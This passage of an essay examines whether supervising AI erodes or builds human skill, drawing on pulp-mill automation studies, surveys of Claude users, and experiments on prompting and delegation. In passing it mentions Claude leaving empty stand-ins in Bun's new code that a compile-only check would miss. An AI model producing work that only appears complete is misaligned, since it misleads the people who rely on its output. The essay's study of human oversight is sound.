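Some engineers were not worried. One said that AI still made them think carefully, and that being able to test ideas quickly had sped up their learning. Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts. A third admitted to getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if needed. That is plausible, since people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them, but it doesn't help someone who never had the skills or doesn't realise that a problem calls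 for them.

One dissenter rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was before AI, which they didn't expect. This is a good reply to anyone who fears having to code alone again. But the paradox of supervision is about skills that people need while they are using AI, so the objection resolves it only if future models won't need a skilled person to check them.

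The study has serious limits. About half the responses came from posts on internal message channels and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. Respondents were not anonymous, and their employer sells the product. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now old models. Above all, Anthropic asked people about their skills instead of testing them. People are poor judges of their own learning and may be no better at judging what they have forgotten. Studies of pilots, accountants and physicians are better evidence of how much skill people lose.

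*Stack Underflow*, an essay in the Summer 2026 issue of The New Atlantis, describes a software engineer at a large technology company who tried a coding exercise, partly for fun, after more than a decade of programming. The engineer understood the problem well enough to teach the solution but couldn't write it, and gave up.

The essay treats this as a warning about supervision, since a manager's work is limited by their technical knowledge. Sometimes an agent tangles a program so badly that the agent can't fix it. An engineer who knows AI tools but not code is then stuck, and a company with billions of lines of code can't start over from scratch.

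But this engineer had lost mostly the ability to write out the code. They still knew how the solution worked, which is closer to what a supervisor needs. I am more worried by the essay's report that engineers there hardly look at the code any more and often just have the AI show that it works. The author plainly hates the idea that AI may improve fast enough for the lost skills not to matter, but concedes that it's possible.

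### How experts notice that something is wrong

In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) use a model of skill developed by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus to explain why years of doing a job help someone judge work they didn't do. In this model, beginners follow explicit rules. With experience they start to recognise whole situations, and experts mostly see what to do without working it out. For example, a new nurse goes through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour and acts, often before the monitors register anything.

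The part of intuition that matters for supervision is its "diagnostic edge", Rousse and Scapini's term for an immediate sense that something has started to go wrong. It prompts the expert to stop and think. Without it, a supervisor might reason well about problems that other people point out but never notice one alone.

One critic of the model, the psychologist Fernand Gobet, thinks it badly underestimates analysis. He explains expertise by the many patterns that experts have stored, which let them recognise a position quickly and guide their search for a response. The disagreement may not matter much for supervision, because experts get both intuitions and stored patterns from seeing a great many cases.

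Rousse and Scapini's main example, however, is someone who supervises code she couldn't have written. "Maya", as they call her, is a real accountant at a restaurant chain, whom one of them worked with as a consultant. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a program for displaying business data. She had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting but had never used Power BI and couldn't program. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code, and nothing worked. Then she began asking it to explain the steps and checking every result against her spreadsheets and the company's accounts. When it returned figures for a whole year instead of the days she had asked for, she saw the mistake at once.

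So Maya needed an old skill, accounting, but not the skill of writing the code. When she couldn't work out how to organise her data, a financial controller in Mexico City, whom she met through a WhatsApp group, showed her how he had done it. This is one success, told by a consultant about a client, but it is enough to show that "you can only check what you could have made" is too strong.

### Does checking take the skill of producing?

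Some checks take hardly any skill. Someone who can't write a sorting program can still see whether a list is in alphabetical order. A programmer can run tests in seconds on code that would have taken a week to write. In such cases, supervisors can lose much of their skill at doing the work themselves without much harm.

Many real checks are of this kind. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they had checked code from an AI. Of these scientists, 22.5% ran the code and inspected the output, 19.4% read the code, and 16.2% looked at a plot. Only 7.5% compared the result with a known one, as Maya did. One scientist was satisfied because the output resembled the data they had been using. This check would catch a program that produced nonsense, but probably not one that dropped a tenth of the patients without warning.

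Tests have a similar weakness, because they cover only the cases someone thought to test. For example, checking only whether Bun's new code compiled would have missed Claude's empty stand-ins.

Design is harder to check. Suppose an AI builds a website that sells concert tickets. When a customer picks a seat, the program checks that the seat is free, takes the payment and then marks the seat as sold. It works every time the owner tries it. But when a popular concert goes on sale, two people choose the same seat within a second of each other. The program finds the seat free both times because it hasn't yet recorded either sale, so it sells the seat twice.

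The design was wrong from the start, but the flaw wasn't visible on the page, and an ordinary test with one customer would pass. A programmer who had once struggled with a similar bug would probably ask what happens when two people click at once. They could ask this without being able to write the website themselves, but they would need to know how this sort of program fails. Most people who know that learned it by building such programs and watching them fail.

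There is some evidence from sport that doing a thing changes how people see it. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, a review, describes a study in which 35 gymnastics judges rated videos of vaults. Judges who had performed vaults looked more at the gymnasts' legs. But judges with higher qualifications rated the vaults better, so training in judging probably matters too. *Unconscious Effects of Action on Perception* reports that active basketball players were quicker and more accurate at predicting whether a free shot would go in. I wouldn't rely heavily on this evidence, because watching a body move is very different from reading a contract or a program.

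Being able to produce work is also not enough to make someone good at checking it. To spare people from reading AI-written code, the AI can write assertions for them to check instead. These are short statements of what must be true when the program runs, such as that an account balance never falls below zero. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) examined how well programmers could tell whether such assertions were correct and complete, and found that they judged poorly and were too confident. Checking can also fail through inattention, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that someone can go on reviewing and approving an agent's work while barely taking in the details that need human judgement.

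Better tools might reduce the skill needed to check AI's work. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) proposes that users approve a plain-language description of what a program does, and that software then verify the code against it. This should help when the AI has misunderstood the request. It would help less with the ticket website, because "check that the seat is free, take payment, mark it as sold" sounds sensible. Plain language also may not be the best format. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked business users to judge code from written explanations and encouraged them to distrust the AI. Its findings suggest that they might judge more reliably from another format, such as a spreadsheet that splits a calculation into separate columns.

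I think the premise holds only in a weaker form. A supervisor needn't be able to produce the work, but often needs knowledge that people have so far gained mainly by producing it. That still leaves the next generation with a problem, but perhaps a more manageable one, because they might be able to gain the knowledge in another way. Rousse and Scapini suggest that a new accountant could do only some reconciliations (matching one set of records against another) by hand. The trainee would then compare the AI's work with known examples and practise finding out why it had failed, while a more experienced accountant explained what they had missed. They call this answer exploratory. It would also require a firm to pay two people to study mistakes in work that the AI could have finished alone, though with some errors remaining.

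## The view that it depends on how much of the thinking the worker still does

On the intermediate view, supervising AI can build a person's skills or let them fade, depending on which parts of the thinking they still do. Some of the most useful evidence comes from paper and pulp mills, where many operators moved from the factory floor into control rooms as the mills adopted computers in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers who studied the change disagreed about what the operators had to learn.

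### From the factory floor to the control room

Pulp mill operators used to judge the process partly by how the pulp felt and smelled. Under computer control, the same operators sat at a screen and read figures. The psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described this change in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). One operator told her that thinking had become part of the job. She called the old skill action-centred, because it relied on the body and the senses and people could use it without putting it into words. She called the new skill intellective. An operator with intellective skill can treat a number as standing for something out of sight, work out what several numbers imply together, and choose the commands that will correct a problem.

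Operators took time to learn this. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* reconstructs the theory from Zuboff's book and collects the passages behind each step. At first, operators felt they had lost contact with their work, and they distrusted the data. One said the biggest problem was knowing what a number meant. Once they worked out what each figure stood for, many started using the data to study trends, relationships and underlying causes that nobody could have pointed to on the factory floor. Zuboff expected much of this reasoning to become second nature eventually, leaving operators free to think about improvements.

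If she was right, these operators learned something new, since it is hard to smell a trend across a whole plant. But Zuboff did not think it would happen by itself. A computer that runs a process also records what is going on, which she called "informating". Managers can help workers learn from these records, or they can ignore them and use the computer only to save labour. In the offices she studied, managers chose to automate, and the clerks' work became no more intellectual. For intellective skill to grow, she thought managers had to:

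- give operators real problems to solve with the data, because people develop the skill by using it;
- support their education, because reasoning from data resembles the scientific reasoning that schools teach;
- let them interpret the data together;
- keep their roles loose enough for them to take on new tasks;
- give them a reason to care, because the quality of the work depends on mental effort;
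- open the data to them and share authority over decisions.

Sharing authority was hard because managers' authority rested partly on knowing more than the workers did. Zuboff described a vicious circle in which managers who didn't trust workers' judgement limited their discretion, and workers with no discretion stopped trying. In one case, she blamed disappointing performance on the operators' failure to notice things in the data, explore it or experiment with it. People who approve whatever an AI produces fail in a similar way, and their manager may find no particular mistake to point to.

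The theory rests on case studies, and hardly anyone has tested it. Burton-Jones looked at 186 articles that cited the book, published in nine leading information-systems journals up to 2011. Most of them, 153, mentioned it only in passing, and its ideas about intellective skill were among those researchers had mostly ignored.

### How much of the old skill the new one contains

The Swedish researcher Perby, who also studied pulp production, disagreed with Zuboff about what the new skill consisted of. As Nilsson reports in *Handling the unexpected* (1998), Perby argued that control-room knowledge is rooted in manual work, and that the difficulties Zuboff saw were limited to the period just after the change. In the long run, operators learn to "see through" the screen to the machinery behind it. If a temperature reading suddenly jumps, the operator has to decide whether the tank is overheating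 or the sensor has failed, and someone who knows how the tank normally behaves is more likely to be right.

Perby also thought that this ability was hard to develop, and that the lack of contact with the physical process did some lasting harm. Her account is therefore more reassuring than Zuboff's about experienced operators but more worrying about anyone who starts in the control room.

Nilsson's own study of a Swedish chemical factory called Chemitech shows how a job can keep up that contact. Sixteen operators ran nine reactor systems, two of them fully automated, two partly automated and five manual. The operators switched systems every three weeks, so everyone kept some manual practice. When running a reactor by hand, they listened to the flow in the pipes, felt the pipes' temperature and looked into the reactor through a small window. A new operator could run one system after a few weeks,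 but took several years to handle most products on all nine.

They needed the practice because, if the power failed, they had limited time to bring the reactions to a stable state by hand. Even with the rotation, eight of the eleven operators Nilsson interviewed felt they needed to know more about what to do in an emergency. The company planned to automate the remaining reactors soon, and Nilsson expected future operators to have very little training in manual control.

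Penn and Scattergood (1985), in *Deskilling or enskilling?*, found something close to what Perby described in three British paper mills. Production workers there read computer-controlled dials, then used their traditional understanding of papermaking to decide how to respond. But the study's most important finding was a rapid increase in maintenance skills. Penn and Scattergood proposed a "compensatory theory of skill", on which automation takes skill out of some jobs, mainly in production, and adds it to others, such as maintenance, and they ended up accepting a modified version of it. The theory is a good reply to Braverman's claim that skill declines overall, but a production worker doesn't benefit from the added skill if somebody else gets the maintenance job.

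Control room operators do keep learning, though perhaps not what they would need in a crisis. Gustavsson, a researcher at Linköping University, studied four shift teams in a paper mill and concluded that most of their learning was getting better at their existing jobs.

These studies suggest that the intermediate view needs qualifying, because an operator may do a lot of thinking in front of a screen and still do it badly without knowing the process that the figures describe. For someone who supervises AI, the equivalent of walking onto the factory floor might be reading some of the code or original documents as well as the AI's summary.

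### Where a worker's skill can still make a difference

Zuboff and Perby wrote about industrial plants, where computers displayed information about a physical process. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) models office work done with AI. In this model, a person decides what the task requires, gives the AI input, judges the result, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Skill can matter in prompting, evaluating and editing.

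When the system supplies its own input and anyone can judge the output, an expert has nowhere to use their expertise. The model then predicts levelling, meaning that novices catch up with experts. When people have to write their own prompts, or when judging and editing the output takes knowledge, it predicts that experts will gain more. Crowston and Bolici illustrate this with a dozen studies, including these:

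| Work | What the person still did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Judged whether a suggested document fitted the problem | New and less skilled agents gained most |
| Building a web page | Described each element and looked at how it came out | 95% of non-programmers finished in about the same time as professional programmers |
| Assigning billing codes to medical records | Ruled out wrong suggestions | More experienced coders gained most |
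| Searching for earlier patents | Added search terms that the AI had missed | People with expert advice were more likely to find the patent that mattered |
| Rating mutual funds | Worked the AI's rating into a written explanation | Explanations got worse, especially those by junior analysts |
| Selling credit cards | Made the sale alone, after an AI had screened the customers | Top agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as bottom agents |

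Experience hardly mattered for the programmers working on the web page, since anyone can see whether a button is in the right place. It still mattered for the medical records, because rejecting a plausible but wrong billing code takes knowledge of the codes.

Crowston and Bolici classify seven of the twelve studies as deskilling, four as maintaining the value of skill, and one, the credit card study, as upskilling. By "deskilling" they mean that the job requires less skill, whether or not workers lost any. The credit card study is an odd example of upskilling through AI, because the agents did the skilled part of the job without AI.

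At least one result fits the model poorly. In a study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, programmers wrote their own prompts and had to check and edit the code, so under the model, experts should have gained more. If anything, the less experienced programmers gained more, although the difference was only marginally significant. Crowston and Bolici were surprised to find no study in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. They also built the model from a few examples, so its fit with those examples is weak evidence that it would predict new ones.

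A model could predict perfectly who produces the best work with AI and still leave out what people learn from doing it. Crowston and Bolici call it an open question whether non-experts who use an AI system learn the task or no longer need to. They also see a problem if AI handles the common cases and leaves the unusual ones to people, because newcomers used to learn on the common cases. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms as one of the ironies of automation.

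### The help offered and the thinking done

Fan's framework, which supplied the notation for output (Y) and learning (ΔK), distinguishes the kind of help a system offers (Z) from the thinking the person does (A). The help might be a finished answer, a hint, or feedback on the person's own attempt. Fan treats A as a profile with several parts, such as planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting, because someone may do all of the planning and none of the verifying.

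Suppose two junior lawyers use the same program to draft a clause that limits a client's liability. One copies the draft into the contract. The other lists what the clause has to cover before asking for it, notices that the draft leaves out fraud, and works out whether the omission matters. The second lawyer has done the planning, the verifying and perhaps some correcting. Even a program that offers only hints doesn't ensure that people think, because they can click through the hints until one gives the answer away.

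Fan also points out that making decisions is different from doing the thinking. A person can approve every step and still leave the reasoning to the AI. A system can also decide what a student works on next and leave all of the reasoning to the student. "Human in the loop" usually refers to decisions. Sumner decided when to merge the new version of Bun, but Claude had done nearly all the writing and much of the reviewing.

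The claim that learning depends on how much of the thinking the worker still does is plausible, and Fan calls it a strong and consistent candidate, but not an established one. Three experiments that Fan reviews randomly assigned people to different kinds of help, and the kind of help affected how well they learned. None randomly assigned people to do more or less of the thinking. In studies that gave everyone the same tool and observed how they used it, people who kept more of the thinking generally learned more, but they may also have been more motivated or more able to begin with. A better test would give everyone the same tool and instruct a randomly chosen half to use it differently, for example by writing down their own answer first.

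AI companies' records can't settle this either. In one large set of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the most common pattern, at 32.6%, was for the user to hand over a task and receive a result. But this label describes only the exchange, so a user who spent an hour checking the result against their own notes would get the same label as one who never read it.

Doing more of the thinking isn't always better, at least for beginners. Fan cites a trial in which students who received only questions to reflect on often failed to act on them. A beginner who has to plan, produce and check everything alone may get stuck.

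### Doing and supervising as practice

Whether a task builds skill depends on more than how much thinking the worker does. The table compares the practice people usually get from doing work themselves with what they get from supervising an AI that does it.

| | Doing the work | Supervising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every task requires the skill, but a person finishes fewer tasks | More tasks go past, but only those the person really examines count as practice |
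| Effort | The person has to find an answer, and can't finish without one | Looking for a subtle error can be hard work, but approving the result takes none |
| Speed and clarity of feedback | Many mistakes get in the way of the next step, and the person knows who made them | Tests can give quick feedback, but a person may never hear about an error they missed, or know whether the AI or the instructions caused it |
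| Range of difficulty | Runs from routine tasks to hard ones, so a beginner can start with the easy ones | The AI handles most easy cases, so the ones that need a person tend to be unusual |
| Responsibility for the result | The person made the thing and usually has to explain it | The person still answers for the result, but can find it easier to blame the tool |

The biggest difference between doing the work and supervising an AI that does it is probably effort. Research on desirable difficulties suggests that the effort of finding an answer is part of how people learn. Someone who does the work has to make that effort, while a supervisor has to choose to make it, often at the end of a long day when the output looks fine.

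Supervisors could see a wider variety of cases than people who do the work themselves. An architect might design two buildings a year, but could examine fifty AI designs in that time and see many more ways for a building to go wrong. An experienced worker may also learn very little from doing a routine task for the thousandth time. So supervision could be better practice for some people, if they examine the work closely and later find out whether they were right.

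Employers could change much of this with drills like those Appiah suggests, or by asking people to explain work before they approve it. Without such measures, according to the table, supervisors have fewer reasons to think hard and less information about how well they are doing.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula shows how a worker's share of the thinking might affect skill over time. The numbers are made up, and the formula is only an illustration:

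next month's skill = (1 − d) × this month's skill + g × a × n

Here d is the fraction of skill the worker forgets each month, g is the most they can gain from one task, a is their share of the thinking (from 0 to 1), and n is the number of tasks they complete each month.

Skill stops changing when the monthly gain equals the monthly loss, which happens when

skill = g × a × n / d

Let d = 0.05, g = 0.5 and n = 20. Someone who does all the thinking (a = 1) gains 10 points a month and settles at 200, because 5% of 200 is also 10. Someone who does a tenth of the thinking (a = 0.1) gains 1 point a month and settles at 20.

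AI also lets people do more tasks. If the worker who does a tenth of the thinking completes three times as many, their skill settles at 60 instead of 20, which is still far below 200. In the formula, skill depends on a × n, so a worker who completes three times as many tasks can hand over up to two-thirds of the thinking on each one without losing skill. A worker who does a tenth of the thinking would need to complete 200 tasks a month to stay at 200.

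The time the change takes also matters. The table shows an experienced worker who starts at 200 and then drops to doing a tenth of the thinking, and two newcomers who start at 0. All three do 20 tasks a month.

| Months | Experienced worker, a = 0.1 | Newcomer, a = 1 | Newcomer, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 152 | 53 | 5 |
| 12 | 117 | 92 | 9 |
| 24 | 73 | 142 | 14 |
| 60 | 28 | 191 | 19 |

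After a year, the experienced worker still has about 117 points, more than a newcomer who has done all the thinking for the same year. A manager who compared the two would probably see nothing wrong. The newcomer overtakes the experienced worker in the fifteenth month. Even then, people may not notice if the AI has done most of the work throughout, because the output doesn't show how much skill that worker has left.

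The formula treats a as one number, whereas Fan's A has several parts. Someone who checks code carefully but never writes any is practising one skill and neglecting another, so each skill would need its own equation. The equations would also have to be linked if Perby was right that people who have done the manual work learn more from each hour in the control room.

It also assumes all thinking teaches equally well. If most of the learning comes from a few hard decisions, a worker who keeps those and hands over the rest might do a tenth of the thinking and get half the benefit, while a worker who keeps only the easy parts might get almost none. Good explanations from an AI could raise g, and tasks that are much too hard for a beginner could bring it close to zero, however much of the thinking the beginner does.

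The rate of forgetting isn't constant either. People probably lose some skills faster than others, and since relearning a skill is usually quicker than learning it the first time, the experienced worker might soon recover from 73. The formula also doesn't measure how much skill the job needs. A score of 117 may be ample for checking a reliable AI but far too low for taking over when it fails.

### Whether workers will keep the thinking

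All of this assumes that workers will keep a reasonable share of the thinking, and many may feel unable to. Suppose two programmers work on the same team. One studies everything the AI writes and finishes 20 tasks a month. The other runs the tests, approves the code and finishes 60. If their manager counts finished tasks, the careful programmer will soon have to explain why they are so slow. Both might prefer to keep their skills, but it would be hard for either to be the only one working slowly enough to do so. If competition works like this everywhere, the intermediate view is correct in theory but leads to much the same forecast as the view that supervision uses up old skills.

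Zuboff saw a similar pressure on managers, who could often justify spending on new technology only if it replaced labour. People may also hand over more of the thinking when nobody pushes them to. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment in which expert recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with a less accurate system were more likely to read the applications carefully, and they assessed them more accurately than recruiters who relied on the better system. So a worker's share of the thinking may fall just because the AI improves.

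The usual reply is that people design tools and jobs, and can design them differently. There are some examples:

- *Passive versus active operator work in automated process control* describes a highly automated control centre where the job was designed to be stimulating while still meeting demands for efficiency.
- *Learning about process control* describes how a Norwegian pulp mill at Tofte made training and workshops part of operators' work. Two of the workshops had made a positive contribution, but it was too early to judge what the training had done for the mill's results.
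- Messeter, in *Operatörens blick*, presents a computer tool that operators at a chemical plant could use to learn together, so that they would keep and develop their knowledge of the work.
- Crowston and Bolici cite a system that gives advice but requires the user to make the final decision. They also cite one that used experts' knowledge and explanations to improve novices' skills.

Small changes could help a lot if the formula is roughly right. If the worker who does a tenth of the thinking did four of their 20 tasks entirely without AI, their skill would settle at 56 instead of 20. But those four tasks would take longer, and someone would have to pay for the extra time.

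AI companies could also change what their products do by default. Several assistants already have a learning mode, which is meant to guide people instead of giving them the answer. Fan expects people to learn as well or better with this kind of help but to perform somewhat worse in the moment, which a worker in a hurry would object to. Companies' defaults affect millions of people, but as of mid-2026, Fan had found no public evaluation of whether any released learning mode improves learning.

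Competition might sometimes give companies a reason to keep workers thinking. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Zuboff expected that the need for efficiency would eventually lead most companies to involve employees in solving problems together. She thought this pressure would be greatest where markets changed quickly or a process was still poorly understood, because companies there would gain most from what workers learned. Elsewhere, it would be easier simply to automate the work.

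The record since then is not very encouraging. Shoshana Zuboff's website quotes an essay that Jannis Kallinikos, then at the London School of Economics, wrote for the book's twentieth anniversary. Kallinikos admired the book but called the outcome "rather disappointing", because those in charge had used automation to keep control. The examples above show that employers can design jobs that keep people thinking, but they don't show that many employers will. Even at Chemitech, the operators got manual practice because the company hadn't finished automating the reactors.

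## Do people get better at using AI with practice?

People probably do get better at using AI with practice, but the evidence is much stronger for some supervisory skills than for others. A short course can teach people to write better instructions, and at least some of the improvement lasts. It is far less clear that ordinary work teaches people to catch an AI's mistakes, the skill the replacement view most depends on.

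### Long-standing users of Claude

The largest set of data comes from a company that sells AI. Anthropic (2026), in *Learning curves*, sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026, some from its Claude.ai chat service and some from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. It then compared Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users' conversations were more likely to succeed:

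| What the comparison held constant | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 percentage points |
| The task and the narrow type of request | About 3 points |
| Those two, plus the model, the country and the purpose (work, study or personal) | About 4 points |

The second row shows that most of the gap remains when people ask for much the same thing, such as a valuation of a particular company. People who had used Claude for longer also went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a whole task.

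Anthropic says this is consistent with learning by doing but could have other causes. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less careful and reported that getting good results from AI is a skill that improves with practice.

The gap may also exist because early adopters were different to begin with. A financial analyst and a first-year student might both ask Claude to value a company, but the analyst would probably have asked a better question even on their first day using it. Anthropic compared people with similar requests, but that can't remove differences in what they already knew, so part of the gap may come from skill in their field.

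Another possible explanation is that people who get poor results leave. Suppose 100 people sign up and use Claude equally often. Half succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 70%, and none of them ever improves. As newcomers they average 65%. If 40 of the less successful people give up within six months, the 60 who remain average just over 68%, more than three points higher than the newcomers.

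Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It could identify when a user had received a finished valuation and seemed happy with it, but not whether the figures later proved accurate. A conversation could count as a success even if the user had accepted a wrong answer without noticing.

The comparison may also understate how much people learn, because time since signing up is a crude measure of practice. Someone who joined a year ago and came back twice counts as experienced, while someone who switched to Claude last week after three years with ChatGPT counts as new. It's also possible that practice makes no difference. Following the same people from their first week would be a much better test.

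### An ability distinct from solving problems alone

There is better evidence that skill with AI exists as something separate. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

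probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the model Riedl and Weidmann adapt, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time, and someone one point above that gets it right 73% of the time. Their version gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. If using AI well required only good reasoning, a single number per person would predict performance both alone and with AI.

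*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that two numbers predicted the answers better than one, and that the improvement was about five times its standard error. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that people with a high κ were simply passing on the AI's answers. If they were, their skill should have helped only with questions the AI could solve by itself. But people who gained more from the AI on those questions also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't solve, with a correlation of 0.80.

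These people seem to be good at theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks. It predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with how much a person was taking its perspective at that moment. Someone good at this might think to mention that the client has already rejected the obvious solution, which the AI has no way of knowing.

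This makes it likely that supervisory skill is real, but it doesn't show that people gain it by using AI. People develop theory of mind long before they use AI, and a good teacher or manager may have a high κ from the start. The two abilities also aren't independent in practice, since people who were better at the problems alone did best overall with AI, although weaker ones gained more from it.

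θ also measures general reasoning and not field skill. *Prompt Coach* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with field skill, because it scored the prompts that software developers wrote and found almost no relationship with their years of programming (a correlation of 0.11). But years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, and the scores were for the prompts, not for the finished software. A veteran might write a careless prompt and still be the only person on the team to notice that the resulting code is wrong.

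### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Researchers at several business schools tried to work out what people learn from different ways of using AI. As Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, they gave 244 consultants the same business problem and access to GPT-4, which is now an old model. The consultants had to read interview notes and financial data about a fictional company, recommend one of its three brands for investment and write a memo to the chief executive. The researchers studied nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and sorted the consultants into three groups (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding):

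| Group | Share | How they worked | What the researchers think they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI at every stage | Skill with AI, while keeping their field skill |
| Centaurs | 14% | Controlled the analysis and asked the AI for particular kinds of help | Field skill, but little skill with AI |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over the whole problem in one or two prompts | Neither |

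*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a "centaur" who asked AI for the formula for a market's growth rate and then calculated the rate in Excel. Of the "self-automators," 44% submitted the AI's output unchanged.

The researchers inferred these gains in skill without testing them. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, they had time-stamped records of the exchanges, scores for the memos and follow-up interviews. That is good evidence of how people worked on one task, but not of what they could do a month later. The consultants also chose how to work, so those who experimented most with prompts may already have liked experimenting with AI.

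The accuracy scores count against the idea that fluency with AI can replace field skill. Cyborgs, who were credited with learning to use AI, chose the right brand less often than centaurs, who were credited with learning little about it. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, as many guides recommend, and its replies persuaded them to choose the wrong answer.

That result looks less strange if supervisory skill includes knowing which work to keep for oneself. The researchers treated skill with AI mostly as conversational skill, which meant knowing how to prompt, when to push back, and how to get more out of the exchange. The centaurs had little of that skill, but they were good at deciding which parts of the problem to do themselves, and that seems to have mattered more on this task.

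### What workers say they have learned

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. One had asked ChatGPT to write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and could now use Excel's VLOOKUP function without help. Another pasted in job descriptions and asked it to explain the technologies in them, which helped her talk to candidates without embarrassing herself. The first recruiter got better at spreadsheets and the second learned about the jobs she was filling, but neither described getting better at directing or checking an AI. The second also said she would have learned far more from proper training, and that when she asked candidates the questions ChatGPT had written she was "just reading from a prompter".

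Professionals in the Netherlands were more likely to describe using AI as a skill in itself. Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan interviewed 38 of them, mostly early in their careers, for *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* (2026). About half had reconsidered which skills mattered, and they often ranked writing prompts and validating output above drafting or summarising. One thought knowing how to prompt for code mattered more than mastering a programming language. Still, about 70% described ways in which using AI had left their skills largely unchanged, and about 80% expected that it could harm skills over time.

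One of the Dutch interviewees said that since AI had improved their first drafts, colleagues were sending back only two comments, and "ultimately, you learn a lot less from it". Usage records would not show this loss. If the comments used to explain why a plausible sentence was wrong, the interviewee had lost some of the best available training in checking AI.

Anthropic (2026) ran a much larger survey for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, linking the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. 68% said they learned more with AI. People who mostly handed over whole tasks were about as likely to say this as people who worked through tasks with Claude. Delegating may do less harm to learning than critics fear, or people may be unable to tell how much they are learning, like the undergraduates who preferred cramming. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments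 and don't rule out a loss of skill.

The interviews and the survey are more useful for showing what people think the skill involves. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines "AI interaction competence" as writing precise prompts and verifying the results. Someone could easily be good at one and bad at the other, so the rest of the evidence makes more sense when the parts of supervisory skill are considered separately.

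### Choosing what to delegate

Experienced users delegate differently. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for its coding tool, Claude Code, which normally asks permission before it takes certain actions. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

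A generous interpretation is that they had stopped wasting attention on routine steps and saved it for when something looked wrong. Confirming this would require checking whether they interrupted at the right moments. The figures are equally compatible with people simply growing more trusting, or with the product improving.

People's trust in AI can change without much evidence. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people wrote with a language model and rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability as they went. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.14 with each exchange and self-confidence fell by 0.16. The average participant had fewer than five exchanges, hardly enough to learn where the model is reliable.

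Knowing a field may help more than practice with AI. Among the recruiters, one with 13 years' experience wouldn't trust AI to screen candidates, and another with 14 didn't want it used in interviews. A recruiter with one year's experience assumed there were tasks she shouldn't give it, but couldn't name one. These are only three people, and the experienced recruiters' limits may not be the right ones.

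*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who rated themselves as more expert were more willing to delegate, with a correlation of 0.48. This might be because experts feel able to catch mistakes. But the measure of expertise included how often people already used AI for each skill, which could account for some of the correlation. The paper also measured willingness to delegate, so it doesn't show whether the experts delegated the right things.

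Ordinary work is a poor way to learn when to use AI because people rarely see how the other choice would have turned out. If a lawyer delegates a contract to AI and the client is satisfied, the lawyer doesn't find out whether their own draft would have been better. Kellogg told Walsh that companies should let new employees experiment with AI during their first weeks and give them feedback on the results, so that they learn where it works for them. An employer could do this fairly cheaply by having people complete a few tasks both with and without AI.

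### Instructing

The best evidence that people improve at using AI is for instructing it, and most of that evidence comes from teaching people how. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students in an introductory programming course were taught, in one of four ways, to prompt an AI to help them learn. The shortest lesson took most students less than a minute and the longest took about 37 minutes. Six weeks later, the four groups still scored 6, 15, 17 and 24 percentage points higher than they had at the start. Groups that had to engage more actively gained more, and the extra time didn't explain the difference.

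Few studies of this kind test the same people again after six weeks, as this one did. But the students learned how to ask for help that teaches, and the same habits may not much benefit a programmer under a deadline who needs to get working software out of an agent.

In *Prompt Coach*, developers' prompts scored an average of 71.7 after an hour with an AI tutor, a relative improvement of 13.7%, although individual results ranged from no improvement to 38%. The scores came from the same model, with the same setup, that the tutor used to evaluate prompts during the lesson, so the developers may partly have learned what that model scores highly. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) found that practice helped school pupils include background information in their prompts. Pupils who already used AI more tended to write better prompts at the start, but the correlation was weak (0.27).

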